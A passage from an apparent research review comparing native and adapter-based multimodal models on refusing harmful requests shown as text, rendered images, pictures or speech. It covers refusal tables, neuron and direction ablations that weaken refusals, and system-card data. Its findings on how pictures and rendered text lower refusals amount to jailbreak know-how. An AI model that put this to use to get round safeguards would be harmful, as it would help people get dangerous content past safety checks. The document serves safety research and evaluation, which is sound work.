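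These figures are averages over three training runs that varied a good deal, but the rare phrase lowered the refusal rate in every run. Aerni and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that a concept can exist separately in words and in images, even in a unified model. A simpler explanation is that the refusal training never included the rare phrase, and a text-only model might also miss an unfamiliar synonym. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a control in which the model learns the phrase from written descriptions instead of pictures. In either case, Janus-Pro didn't extend a refusal from the words it was trained on to the images those words stood for, and a shared backbone didn't make up for the missing examples.

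## Native and adapter-based models compared on the same tests

Chameleon and Emu3 are too extreme to show whether native models have a cross-modal safety gap. A better test would give the same requests to capable models of both designs. Li and colleagues came closest to this in August 2026, with ten open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters. They call six of them "adapted", meaning that the developers attached an image encoder to a finished text model. These are Qwen2.5-VL-7B, three sizes of Qwen3-VL and two of InternVL3.5. They call the other four natively multimodal: Qwen3.5-9B, a "thinking" version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, Gemma 4 31B, and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.

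### Refusals of harm typed, written and shown

The researchers combined each of their 472 harmful intents with three kinds of typed query and eight image conditions, so each model received 24 versions of every intent, or about 11,300 inputs. The query was the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral sentence asking for the steps of the activity in the image. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture without words, and the harmful request shown in plain type, in handwriting or as a poster. GPT-4o judged which answers were refusals.

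When the user typed the harmful request, attaching a harmful picture lowered refusal rates only slightly on average. Li and colleagues published rates only for individual models, but when these are averaged by group, the refusal rate falls from 92.4% without an image to 91.1% with one for the adapted models, and from 93.0% to 90.7% for the native models.

When a harmless question came with a harmful picture, the adapted models refused 20.7% of the time and the native ones 14.0%. The harm in the picture may explain only a small part of this, because both groups refused nearly as often when the picture was a harmless photograph (16.1% and 10.8%). The questions had nothing to do with the photographs, so some answers counted as refusals may only have explained that the picture doesn't contain the information. The gap between the groups was wider when the harmless question came with an image of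 harmful text. The adapted models then refused 37.9% of the time and the native ones 16.3%, but this difference follows model families more closely than design. Among the adapted models, the three Qwen3-VL models refused 43% to 60% of the time, while the two InternVL models refused 18% and 19%. Gemma, a native model, refused 32.1% of the time, the same rate as the adapted Qwen2.5-VL.

The neutral query matters most here because all the harmful content comes through the image. The table compares refusals under that query with refusals of the same intents typed out. The averages are again calculated from each model's rates.

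| Model | Label in the study | Typed request | Rendered request | Harmful picture | Rendered minus picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapted | 90.7% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Adapted | 85.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Adapted | 97.0% | 95.1% | 89.2% | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Adapted | 97.8% | 97.6% | 88.7% | 8.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Adapted | 92.3% | 89.2% | 57.8% | 31.4 |
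| InternVL3.5-14B | Adapted | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% | 31.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Native | 99.6% | 100.0% | 93.4% | 6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | Native | 98.5% | 93.9% | 50.8% | 43.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Native | 94.5% | 99.5% | 89.1% | 10.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Native | 79.2% | 61.7% | 10.4% | 51.3 |
| Adapted average | | 92.4% | 86.7% | 68.3% | 18.4 |
| Native average | | 93.0% | 88.8% | 60.9% | 27.9 |
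| Native average without GLM | | 97.5% | 97.8% | 77.8% | 20.0 |

The last column compares harm written as text in an image with harm shown visually. It measures how much a model's refusals depend on having words to read, not the cross-modal safety gap, since both inputs are images. Native models seem to depend on words at least as much as adapted ones do. The difference is 27.9 points for the native group and 18.4 for the adapted group. Leaving out GLM lowers the native figure to 20.0.

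The same rates also give the cross-modal gap. Between typed requests and the same requests rendered as images, it averages 5.7 points for the adapted models and 4.2 for the native ones. Between typed requests and wordless pictures, it averages 24.1 points for the adapted models and 32.0 for the native ones. The native group's larger gap on wordless pictures depends on one model, GLM. Without it, the native averages drop to −0.3 and 19.8 points, both below the adapted models' averages.

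Thinking may distort these averages more than design does. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the wordless pictures, but its thinking version refused only 50.8%. These are two versions of one model, so an encoder can't explain the difference. The only two models labelled as thinking versions are both in the native group, and they have its two lowest rates on pictures. Without them, the native group's difference between written and shown harm would be 8.5 points, less than half the adapted group's, which would suggest that native training helps a good deal. (Some of the effect of thinking could be an artifact. Li and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens in a later part of the study, and if they did so here too, some models may have run out of space before they reached a refusal.)

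Comparing models of similar size is a little fairer. The gap between typed requests and wordless pictures is 7.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 6.2 for Qwen3.5-9B, which come from the same company. For the larger pair, the gap is 9.1 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and 5.4 for Gemma 4 31B. The native models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B, have the smaller gaps, but with 472 intents, differences of 1.6 and 3.7 points could easily be chance.

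Li and colleagues began with 1,873 intents, cut these to 992 for quality, and then kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This guaranteed high refusal rates on typed requests, so the experiment can't test whether native training weakens refusals of text, as the integration explanation predicts. The filter probably also makes every gap look larger than it would with unselected requests, because only the typed version had to pass it.

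### Which of the four models are native

Li and colleagues cite Shukor and colleagues for the term "natively multimodal", but at least Gemma and GLM don't meet Shukor and colleagues' stricter definition. All four models have a separate image encoder, but they differ in whether their training included images from the start.

GLM-4.1V is an adapter-based model. Its developers at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University report in *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) that a small network connects its image encoder, which started from the existing encoder AIMv2-Huge, to the text model GLM-4-9B-0414. They then trained the model on pictures and text for 120,000 steps, each with 1,536 sequences of up to 8,192 tokens, for a total of at most 1.5 trillion tokens. Qwen3-VL had more multimodal training, and Li and colleagues still class it as adapted.

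Gemma 4 31B fits the label "native" better, since Google DeepMind lists images among its pretraining data and doesn't mention building it from an earlier text model. But like most of its family, it has a frozen encoder, and the encoder-free 12B version wasn't among the ten models tested.

Qwen3.5 is harder to classify as native or adapter-based. It also has a vision encoder, which is listed in Qwen's model card for the 9B version. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) says that a later model reuses this encoder. Alibaba Cloud's announcement describes Qwen3.5 as building on the architecture of an earlier model, Qwen3-Next. But a model can reuse an architecture without reusing its trained weights, and Alibaba Cloud doesn't say there whether training started from the weights of a finished text model.

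| Model in the native group | Separate image encoder | Began from a finished text model | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Yes | Yes | Adapter-based |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes, frozen in pretraining | No sign of it | Native, with an encoder |
| Qwen3.5-9B, both versions | Yes | Not disclosed | Probably native, with an encoder |

If GLM is counted as adapted instead, the adapted models have the larger difference between written and shown harm. It is 23.1 points for the seven adapted models and 20.0 for the three native ones, two of which are versions of the same model. Because reclassifying one model reverses the ordering, neither ordering is strong evidence.

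The experiment can still address the narrower question of whether pretraining on pictures makes a model with an encoder refuse harmful inputs evenly. Gemma did not quite do so. It refused 99.5% of rendered requests but 89.1% of harmful pictures, a gap much like that of the adapted Qwen3-VL-32B. A supporter of the attachment explanation could still attribute this gap to the encoder, since all ten models have one. Settling that dispute would require testing a model without an encoder.

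### Looking for the neurons that cause refusals

Li and colleagues also examined how the models refuse. They looked for "safety neurons", single numbers inside the language backbone that help to cause a refusal. If a model had one mechanism for harmful text and harmful pictures, the same kind of search should find it with either input. The search had four steps:

1. The researchers recorded the model's activations for harmful requests that it refused and harmless ones that it answered. Out of roughly a million neurons, they kept about 2,000 whose values differed most between the two.
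2. They tested the most promising 500 by silencing them one at a time. Silencing means fixing a neuron at its average value for harmless requests, as if the request had looked safe.
3. They measured how far this lowered the probability that the answer would begin with a refusal, and compared the drop with the drops from 300 other neurons.
4. They kept the confirmed neurons silent and searched again, twice, because backup neurons can take over when the main ones stop working.

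The test in the third step can be written as

effect of n = average of [ P(refusal) − P(refusal with n silenced) ]

Z = (effect of n − average effect of the control neurons) / (standard deviation of those effects)

where the first average is over 250 harmful requests. Suppose silencing a neuron lowers the probability of refusal from 0.90 to 0.85, an effect of 0.05. If the control neurons have an average effect of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, Z is 5, far more than chance would produce.

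The researchers used 900 harmful and 900 harmless typed requests, and 2,417 harmful and 2,417 harmless pictures. They paired every picture with the same neutral sentence so that the wording couldn't reveal which pictures were harmful. They searched four kinds of component for images and only three for text, which should have made image neurons easier to find.

| | Adapted models | Native models |
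|---|---|---|
| Text safety neurons per model | 48 to 105 | 51 to 130 |
| Image safety neurons per model | 1 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
| Change in refusals of harmful pictures, text neurons silenced | −21.5 points | −17.0 points |
| Change in refusals of harmful pictures, image neurons silenced | +5.7 points | +3.4 points |

(The changes are group averages, calculated from the results for each model. The last native figure covers only the two versions of Qwen3.5, since the search found no image neurons in Gemma or GLM.)

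Both groups have dozens of neurons that matter for refusing text and very few for refusing images. No single neuron passed the test for images in GLM or Gemma. GLM's result is weak evidence, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because the model refused only 5.7% of the images used in the search, leaving hardly any refusals to trace. Gemma's result is much more informative because the model refused more than 90% of those images.

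The few image neurons seem to be tied to the pictures used in the search. Silencing the one found in Qwen2.5-VL cut refusals of similar pictures by 40 points but had no effect on pictures from other sources. A single collection supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures, so the neuron may respond to something that recurs in that collection, such as a style of photograph.

Neurons found with typed requests, by contrast, affected refusals of pictures in nine of the ten models. With GLM left out, silencing these neurons lowered the native group's refusals of harmful pictures by 22.8 points, almost the same as the adapted group's 21.5. Refusals of pictures therefore seem to depend partly on mechanisms that the models use for text. Similarly, D'Incà and colleagues found that refusal directions computed from text also work on pictures. The search with pictures didn't find these neurons again, which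 is a little odd. Perhaps each one contributes too little to a picture refusal to pass the test alone, although silencing them together has a clear effect.

In some models, silencing the text neurons mostly removes stock phrases like "I'm sorry", and the model still declines in other words. To check for this, Li and colleagues divided the drop in refusals as judged by GPT-4o by the drop in refusals containing such phrases. On the 472 typed requests, the ratio was 0.85 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.97 for Gemma, but only 0.09 and 0.13 for the two versions of Qwen3.5. The neurons found in Qwen3.5 may therefore mainly affect how it phrases a refusal, at least for typed requests. This leaves Gemma as the only strong example of a native model with the same pattern as the adapter-based ones.

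The interventions also covered only the language backbone, so they can't distinguish a vision encoder that loses the information about harm from a backbone that receives it and ignores it. Either would produce few image neurons. Li and colleagues list this among their limitations, and it matters here because the attachment explanation is largely about the encoder and connector.

### How many directions a refusal depends on

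A second analysis used whole directions in the activations instead of single neurons. Li and colleagues found the k directions that best separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, v₁ to vₖ, and removed them:

h′ = h − Σᵢ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ

If refusals depend on only a few directions, removing more than those few should lower refusals little further. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions lowered refusals of typed requests by 5 points, and removing 100 lowered them by 7. For images, removing five directions lowered refusals by 33 points, and removing 50 lowered them by 53. The researchers conclude that text safety depends on about five directions and visual safety on at least 50.

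Their own control weakens this conclusion. Removing directions at random also damages a model, and the damage from random removal grew with k too:

| Directions removed | Drop in picture refusals | Drop with random directions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 10 | 40 | 13 | 27 |
| 20 | 37 | 15 | 22 |
| 50 | 53 | 25 | 28 |
| 100 | 43 | 16 | 27 |

After subtracting the random damage, one direction accounts for 25 points and fifty for 28. Li and colleagues point to the growth from 22 to 28 between five directions and fifty, but the growth is half as large when measured from one direction. The text result is also hard to interpret. A drop of 5 to 7 points leaves nearly all the refusals of typed requests in place, so the five directions can't contain most of what makes the model refuse text.

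This analysis can't compare native and adapted models, because the researchers measured picture directions only in four adapted Qwen models. They ran the random control on just one of the four. The neuron counts support their claim that the pattern holds across both kinds of architecture, but the direction measurements don't.

### A benchmark with typed versions of each picture request

*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) matches the content differently. It has 7,405 pairs of pictures and text, of which 1,087 test safety. In these, the picture and the question each look fairly harmless, and the danger appears only when the model combines them. For each pair, Google's Gemini wrote a single typed sentence with the same overall meaning. GPT-5-Nano then judged whether the tested model handled each version safely.

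The comparison covers 13 models. The table gives the safe rate on the typed sentences minus the safe rate on the original pairs, so a positive number means that the model was safer with text. (Liu and colleagues subtract in the other order.)

| Model | Difference in safe rate |
|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-9B | 13.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 8.7 |
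| Gemma 3 4B | 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, thinking | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 7.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.2 |
| MiniCPM-4.5-8B | −4.7 |

Google describes Gemini 2.5 Flash as natively multimodal, but it is in the middle of the table. Its difference is only 0.6 points smaller than that of LLaVA-1.5, which has an attached encoder. The average difference for the twelve open models is 6.7 points. Most of them are adapter-based, though Gemma 3 may not be, because Google DeepMind describes its pretraining as similar to Gemma 4's. If training on several kinds of input from the start were enough to remove the gap, Gemini should be near the bottom of the table. But it is only one model, and Google hasn't disclosed enough about its design or safety tuning to explain its gap.

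The two Qwen3-VL models have almost no gap without thinking, but gaps of 7.5 and 7.9 points with it. Qwen3.5's thinking version also did much worse with pictures in Li and colleagues' experiment. In both cases, the encoder stayed the same. But thinking also helped with harmless requests. Another part of CSR-Bench has 296 of these that contain alarming words or images, and Qwen3-VL-8B handled 63.1% of them properly without thinking and 86.9% with it. The model's tiny safety gap without thinking therefore came with a lot of over-refusal.

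Adding a picture can make a model worse at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, not just more permissive. All 13 models handled these harmless requests worse with a picture than as typed sentences. Gemini properly answered about 98% of the typed versions but 84.5% of the originals with pictures, and its safe rate on the dangerous requests also fell, from about 63% to 54.9%. If it had only become more permissive, it would have answered more of the harmless requests.

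The most likely reason is that the typed versions are easier to understand. Gemini wrote them by combining the picture and the question into one explicit intent, which is the hardest part of the task. The difference in safe rate therefore reflects failures to understand as well as failures to refuse. It may also be biased for or against Gemini, which wrote the sentences.

### Moving the whole instruction into an image

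Rendering the request as an image avoids this problem because the words stay the same. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) used 13 kinds of harmful request from MM-SafetyBench in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*. The benchmark normally presents each request as plain text, with a generated picture, with its key phrase written in an image, or with both. The researchers added a fifth version with the entire instruction in the image and compared its unsafe rate with those of the other four.

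The new version raised the unsafe rate by 11.60 points compared with plain text, the comparison closest to the cross-modal gap. The average rise across all four comparisons was 6.99 points, and the rate rose in 126 of 156 combinations of model, request type and comparison. The rise was 3.74 points for the Qwen model, 7.93 for InternVL and 9.30 for LLaVA.

All three models have an attached encoder, so the experiment confirms the gap in that design but doesn't compare it with a native model. The 11.60 points are about twice the average of 5.7 for Li and colleagues' adapted models, but one figure is an unsafe rate and the other a refusal rate, and some of Lee and colleagues' models are older.

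Their main experiment did include a model that OpenAI describes as a single network trained on text, images and sound, GPT-4o. It wasn't about safety. The researchers gave 13 models a passage that contradicted what the model already believed, either typed or rendered, and counted how often the model followed the passage:

G = 100 × (F_image − F_text) / (F_image + F_text)

F is the share of questions on which the model followed the passage. A model that treats typed and rendered words alike would score zero. GPT-4o scored +9.75 on one set of questions and −14.74 on another, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has an attached encoder, scored +4.09 and +3.80. GPT-4o therefore treated typed and rendered words less consistently than the adapter-based model did. This suggests that training one network on all input types doesn't guarantee that it treats the same words equally in each, though a model could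 be inconsistent about facts and still refuse requests consistently whether they are typed or rendered.

How a model splits up an image can matter as much. LLaVA-1.6-7B splits images into views of 336 × 336 pixels. When Lee and colleagues prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL in the same way, without changing its weights, its score on the second set of questions fell from +9.71 to −37.23, close to LLaVA's −34.92. (The starting score differs from the one above, and they don't explain why.) The reverse change raised LLaVA's score only from −34.92 to −30.91. Lee and colleagues didn't repeat this test with harmful requests, but if refusals are similarly sensitive, two models could have different safety gaps because they prepare images differently, whether or not either is native.

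## What developers of frontier models have disclosed

For most frontier models, only the developer can inspect the model or switch off the filters around it. Developers publish some of their safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) contains an early, unusually direct comparison of typed and spoken requests, although the model is now more than two years old.

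OpenAI describes GPT-4o as trained end to end across text, images and sound, with one neural network processing every input and output. If attached encoders cause the safety gaps, such a model should have little or no gap. But the description doesn't rule out encoders, because a developer can train an encoder end to end with the rest of the model, and GPT-4o's credits list four people as leads for "encoders". OpenAI doesn't say whether it mixed the input types from the start of pretraining or began with a text model.

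### Typed and spoken requests to GPT-4o

OpenAI converted the prompts in its existing text safety tests to audio with Voice Engine, its speech synthesizer. GPT-4o answered each recording aloud, and a text classifier scored a transcript of the answer. Because the typed and spoken prompts had the same words, comparing the results comes close to measuring the true safety gap between text and audio. The GPT-4o system card gives one set of results in its main text and another in an appendix.

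| Measure | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Answers not unsafe, main results | 95% | 93% |
| Harmless requests not refused, main results | 81% | 82% |
| Answers not unsafe, appendix | 99% | 100% |
| Harmless requests not refused, appendix | 89% | 91% |

OpenAI concludes that the refusals GPT-4o learned in text carried over strongly to speech. The model's safety scores are slightly lower for speech than for text in the main results, but slightly higher in the appendix. In all six high-severity categories in the appendix, including instructions for self-harm, speech scores at least as high as text. OpenAI describes both sets of results in the same way and doesn't explain why they differ. Together they suggest that GPT-4o had at most a small safety gap between text and speech on prompts like these. The model also accepted harmless spoken requests at least as often as typed ones, so it wasn't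 refusing speech indiscriminately.

The drop from 95% to 93% is small, but it raises the share of unsafe answers from 5% to 7%, an increase of two-fifths. The evaluation measured whether answers were unsafe, not whether the model refused, so a harmless answer to a misheard request counted as a success.

OpenAI lists several limits of the method. The synthesizer can garble a prompt, and it handles equations and code badly, so the tests leave out most prompts that contain them. Synthetic speech lacks much of what occurs in real use, such as varied intonation, background noise and other people talking. Scoring a transcript misses anything harmful in the sound itself. In a separate test with 27 English-speaking voices from many countries, OpenAI found no difference between voices in how the model refused or complied. But its testers saw safety weaken somewhat when the audio was poor, noisy or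 full of echoes, and when someone interrupted the model. OpenAI calls this evidence anecdotal and gives no figures. The gap for ordinary speech could therefore be larger than the one in the table.

### How precise the comparison is

Whether the two-point drop is real depends on how many prompts OpenAI used, and the card doesn't give a number for either set of results. If the typed and spoken results came from independent samples of n prompts each, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be

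margin = 1.96 × √[ (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / n ]

With 1,000 prompts per condition, the margin of error is 2.1 points, so the true difference could be between about zero and 4 points. With 100 prompts, the margin is 6.6 points, which would be too wide to distinguish GPT-4o from the adapter-based models that Li and colleagues tested. Those models' refusal rates fell by an average of 5.7 points when requests were presented as images of text instead of typed.

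A test needs many prompts to detect such a small difference reliably. For an 80% chance of finding a true two-point drop at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200

Rounding adds a little more doubt. Scores of 0.95 and 0.93 are consistent with a measured difference of anywhere between 1 and 3 points.

OpenAI tested the same prompts as text and as speech, so it could have measured the drop in safety more precisely by comparing the two results for each prompt. If 1% of 1,000 prompts drew an unsafe answer only when typed and 3% only when spoken, the margin of error would shrink to about 1.2 points, well below the 2-point drop. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts whose outcome changed between text and speech, which this calculation requires.

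### What GPT-4o had learned about speech

Even a gap of zero would favor the attachment explanation only if the model had learned its refusals from text. OpenAI partly supports this by crediting the result to safety training on text that transferred to audio. But GPT-4o also had safety training on speech. OpenAI trained it to refuse to identify people by their voices, which raised its rate of correct refusals from 83% to 98%, and to refuse to guess traits such as a speaker's intelligence. It also trained the model on varied voices so that its behavior wouldn't depend on who was speaking, and turned some of its testers' findings into synthetic data. Learning to refuse some spoken requests may have made the model more likely to refuse others, so the result may not come from text training alone.

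A filter may also have helped. In the finished product, OpenAI ran a moderation model over transcripts of the user's speech and GPT-4o's, and blocked responses when the model detected harmful language. It is unclear from the card whether this filter was on during the tests. A footnote to the over-refusal scores mentions conversations being cut off more often than necessary, which may mean some filter was active, but the same footnote is attached to an unrelated test of voices.

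A model doesn't need an end-to-end design to have a low unsafe rate on speech. Qwen3-Omni-30B, which has an attached encoder, had a similar rate of 7.2% in Lin and colleagues' experiment, though that experiment used different prompts and a different judge.

### Images in GPT-4V

OpenAI's two system cards don't offer a clear before-and-after comparison of attached and native designs, because its previous model, GPT-4V, may also have had images in its pretraining. *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) discusses image input as an additional modality for a language model, which sounds like an attached design. But it also states that GPT-4V was trained in the same way as GPT-4, first to predict the next word in a large dataset of text and images.

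The GPT-4V card is more informative about safety tuning. OpenAI built harmful requests with pictures out of typed ones, as follows:

1. GPT-4 picked the two most harmful short phrases in each typed request.
2. The researchers replaced each phrase with a picture from the web. In a question about how to kill people, a picture of a knife stood in for the verb and a picture of people for the noun.
3. Human reviewers removed examples in which the pictures no longer conveyed the original meaning.
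4. OpenAI trained the model to refuse the remaining requests, with varied system messages (instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's turn).

After this training, GPT-4V refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. OpenAI was using images in its safety tuning by 2023, around the time LLaVA's developers trained their model without any safety tuning on images. The coverage explanation's premise, that models learn refusal almost entirely from text, fits LLaVA far better than GPT-4V.

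OpenAI also made screenshots of typed jailbreaks and of a set of typed requests that the model should refuse. On the second set, GPT-4V and the surrounding refusal system together refused 100% of the screenshots, which was the company's target. The system included a tool that read any words in an image and passed them to a text moderation model, so a request in a screenshot faced much the same filter as a typed one. The 100% is a result for the whole product and can't be used to tell how often the model would have refused on its own.

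### OpenAI's current models

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives separate scores for typed requests and for requests that combine text with images. Four categories appear in both tests, if "sexual" in the first corresponds to "erotic" in the second. The table has scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models in that release, and for the thinking version of the older GPT-5.1.

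| Share of answers not unsafe | GPT-5.1, typed | GPT-5.1, with image | GPT-5.6 Sol, typed | GPT-5.6 Sol, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 80.8% | 98.1% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| Extremism | 100% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| Self-harm | 92.6% | 98.4% | 94.5% | 98.9% |
| Sexual content | 93.3% | 99.9% | 94.8% | 98.6% |

Sol's safety scores are 1.3 to 4.4 points higher with images than with typed requests in all four categories. These aren't cross-modal gaps, because the two tests use different requests. OpenAI chose the typed requests from difficult real conversations in which its existing models had fallen short, while the image tests are an older set that it introduced with ChatGPT agent. For hate, the difference in favor of images fell from 17.3 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.7 for Sol, almost entirely because the typed score rose. Because the requests differ, that drop isn't evidence of a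 change in how evenly the models treat the two inputs.

The image tests also omit the categories closest to most of the academic research. The card includes results on text prompts for violent and nonviolent illicit behavior, where Sol gave acceptable answers 93.4% and 98.7% of the time, but the image table covers neither category. These categories would include photographs of weapons with a question about how to make them, a kind of request that open models often fail on. OpenAI also estimated how often Sol would break its content rules in use by having the model write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations, but it excluded conversations with images or sound.

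OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September, with the same image tests. OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than Sol, apart from a drop on hate that isn't statistically significant. This compares two models on requests with images, and doesn't compare images with text. Astra accepts text and images but no sound, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its page for developers. (Astra is no longer the newest model. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, an index of the company's cards, lists later ones for GPT-6.1 Terra and for a new version of its voice model.)

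ChatGPT uses a separate family of models for speech. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind the previous voice mode, which Willison's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) dates to the GPT-4o era. OpenAI tested both models on prompts from users who had agreed to share their recordings, and on synthetic speech it generated from its safety policies to cover difficult cases. Higher scores indicate safer responses.

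| Category | Older model, user prompts | GPT-Live-1, user prompts | Older model, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The older voice model scored 0.63 on spoken requests about illicit behavior, far below the 0.93 in the GPT-4o card, even though the two models came from the same era. The new prompts are probably much harder, since OpenAI aimed them at the areas where it expected its existing models to do worst. That choice exaggerates GPT-Live-1's improvement, because any new model would tend to look better on cases picked for the old one's weaknesses. The lower score also shows that GPT-4o's good result in 2024 applied to the prompts in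 that test and was little guide to performance on harder ones.

The card has no text results for either model, so GPT-Live's cross-modal gap is unknown. If the older model had also scored 0.63 on typed versions of the same prompts, it would have had weak refusals but no cross-modal gap, whereas a typed score of 0.95 would have meant a gap of 32 points.

GPT-Live can hand difficult work to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5. OpenAI left this ability on during testing, so some of the safe answers may have come from a different model. For the user prompts, OpenAI writes that it transcribed the audio before generating a response, so it is unclear whether the models received the recordings or only the transcripts.

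### One outside test of five companies' models

In January 2026, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested five models from several developers in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. They used five sets of typed requests and four sets that combine text with one or more pictures. A moderation model, Qwen3Guard, judged all the answers except those to BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias scored by whether the model chooses the right option.

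BBQ has little to do with refusing harmful requests, so the table also gives the text average without it. The differences are text minus images, so a positive number means the model was safer with text.

| Model | Text | Text without BBQ | Images with text | Difference | Difference without BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 90.0% | 92.1% | −0.6 | −2.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 85.3% | 82.5% | 5.5 | 2.8 |
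| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 89.0% | 83.3% | −3.1 | 5.7 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 84.9% | 72.0% | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 65.8% | 68.0% | −1.4 | −2.2 |

The most relevant pair is Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL is adapter-based, while Gemini 3 Pro is presumably native, because Google describes its predecessor that way. With all the tests included, Qwen3-VL has the better result for images relative to text. The order reverses without BBQ, a multiple-choice test on which Qwen3-VL scored only 45%, so the comparison doesn't establish which design is more evenly safe across text and images.

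On the picture tests alone, the two models' average scores differ by less than a point, and each model leads on some tests. Qwen3-VL did better on harmful memes (80.7% against 72.9%) and Gemini on requests that involve several pictures (80.2% against 74.5%). These results don't show that native training gives a large advantage with pictures.

Prompt selection further weakens the comparison between text and images. For three of the text sets, Ma and colleagues used an open Qwen model to remove easy prompts, then drew 100 from what remained. They didn't filter the image sets. This lowers the text scores relative to the image scores, and may lower Qwen3-VL's text score most if related models tend to fail on the same prompts.

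The choice of judge probably matters as well. On SIUO, one of the picture sets, Ma and colleagues found Qwen3-VL safe 98.2% of the time, while Xiao and colleagues found that its 8-billion-parameter version gave unsafe answers to 46.7% of prompts. The models may differ in size, but the gap is very large. Qwen3Guard is a text moderation model, so it would tend to miss answers that are dangerous only in combination with the picture.

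In a second part of the study, which used deliberate attacks, every model looked far safer with pictures. GPT-5.2's safe rate was 54.3% with text and 97.2% with pictures, and the other four models' rates were 22 to 45 points higher with pictures. The text figures may be mislabeled, since the same table gives GPT-5.2 a refusal rate of 80.8%, oddly higher than its safe rate. Using the refusal rates instead would still leave every model safer with pictures. The obvious reason is that the text attacks were stronger. They included methods that adapt over several conversation turns, while the picture attacks came from fixed collections of prompts.

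### Why the results say little about cause

Even if all these scores came from perfectly matched requests, they wouldn't separate the effect of design from that of safety tuning, because developers of closed models rarely disclose enough about either. The training section of the GPT-5.6 card describes data sources and the use of reinforcement learning, but not how images enter the network. DeepLearning.AI's *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* lists GPT-Live's architecture details and training data as undisclosed. Open models aren't always better documented on these points. For example, Google DeepMind doesn't state which inputs Gemma 4's safety tuning covered.

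OpenAI's system cards suggest that its tuning has covered more than text for years, including images in GPT-4V and some speech in GPT-4o. OpenAI also tested an early version of GPT-Live that had no safety training, to establish a baseline for its human testers. Results for typed and spoken inputs from successive versions could show whether each round of tuning changed refusals for both inputs or only one. The GPT-Live card describes what the testers looked for but includes no scores from those rounds.

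Filters are a further complication, because they can change a measured gap without any change to the model. If the model refuses a share r of harmful requests, and a filter blocks a share f of those it would have answered, the combined rate is

R = r + (1 − r) · f

If a model refuses 90% of typed requests and 65% of the same requests shown as images of text, the gap is 25 points. Adding a filter that catches 80% of what gets through in either form raises the combined rates to 98% and 93%, which shrinks the gap to 5 points. An outside tester who sees only the final answers could conclude that the model treats the inputs almost evenly.

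The same filter can also widen a gap. OpenAI ran text moderation on the words it extracted from images sent to GPT-4V and from speech sent to GPT-4o. The other image and audio filters it describes screened for content such as explicit images, music and unauthorized voices. A photograph of a bomb has no words for text moderation to check. If the model alone refuses 90% of typed requests and 60% of such photographs, and the filter raises only the first figure, to 98%, the gap grows from 30 points to 38.

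Whether a tester can remove a filter's effect from the results depends on where the filter acts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on typed prompts without the system-level safeguards, so those scores mostly reflect the model. In the released product, Sol and Terra also have classifiers that monitor the network's activations and can stop an answer while the model is writing it. GPT-Live's safeguards can steer a response, interrupt it or end the call. An outside tester of either product often couldn't tell such an intervention from a refusal. The same uncertainty applies to Ma and colleagues' results for closed models and to the high scores of GPT-4o and Gemini on Uni-SafeBench.

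## What comparison would isolate the effect of design

Open models avoid the problem of hidden filters, but comparing them still can't isolate the effect of design on refusals. Developers build native and adapter-based models from different data, at different sizes and dates, and with different safety tuning. If the native models in a test had a 10-point smaller gap, any of these differences could be the reason.

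| Difference besides design | How it can change the gap | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
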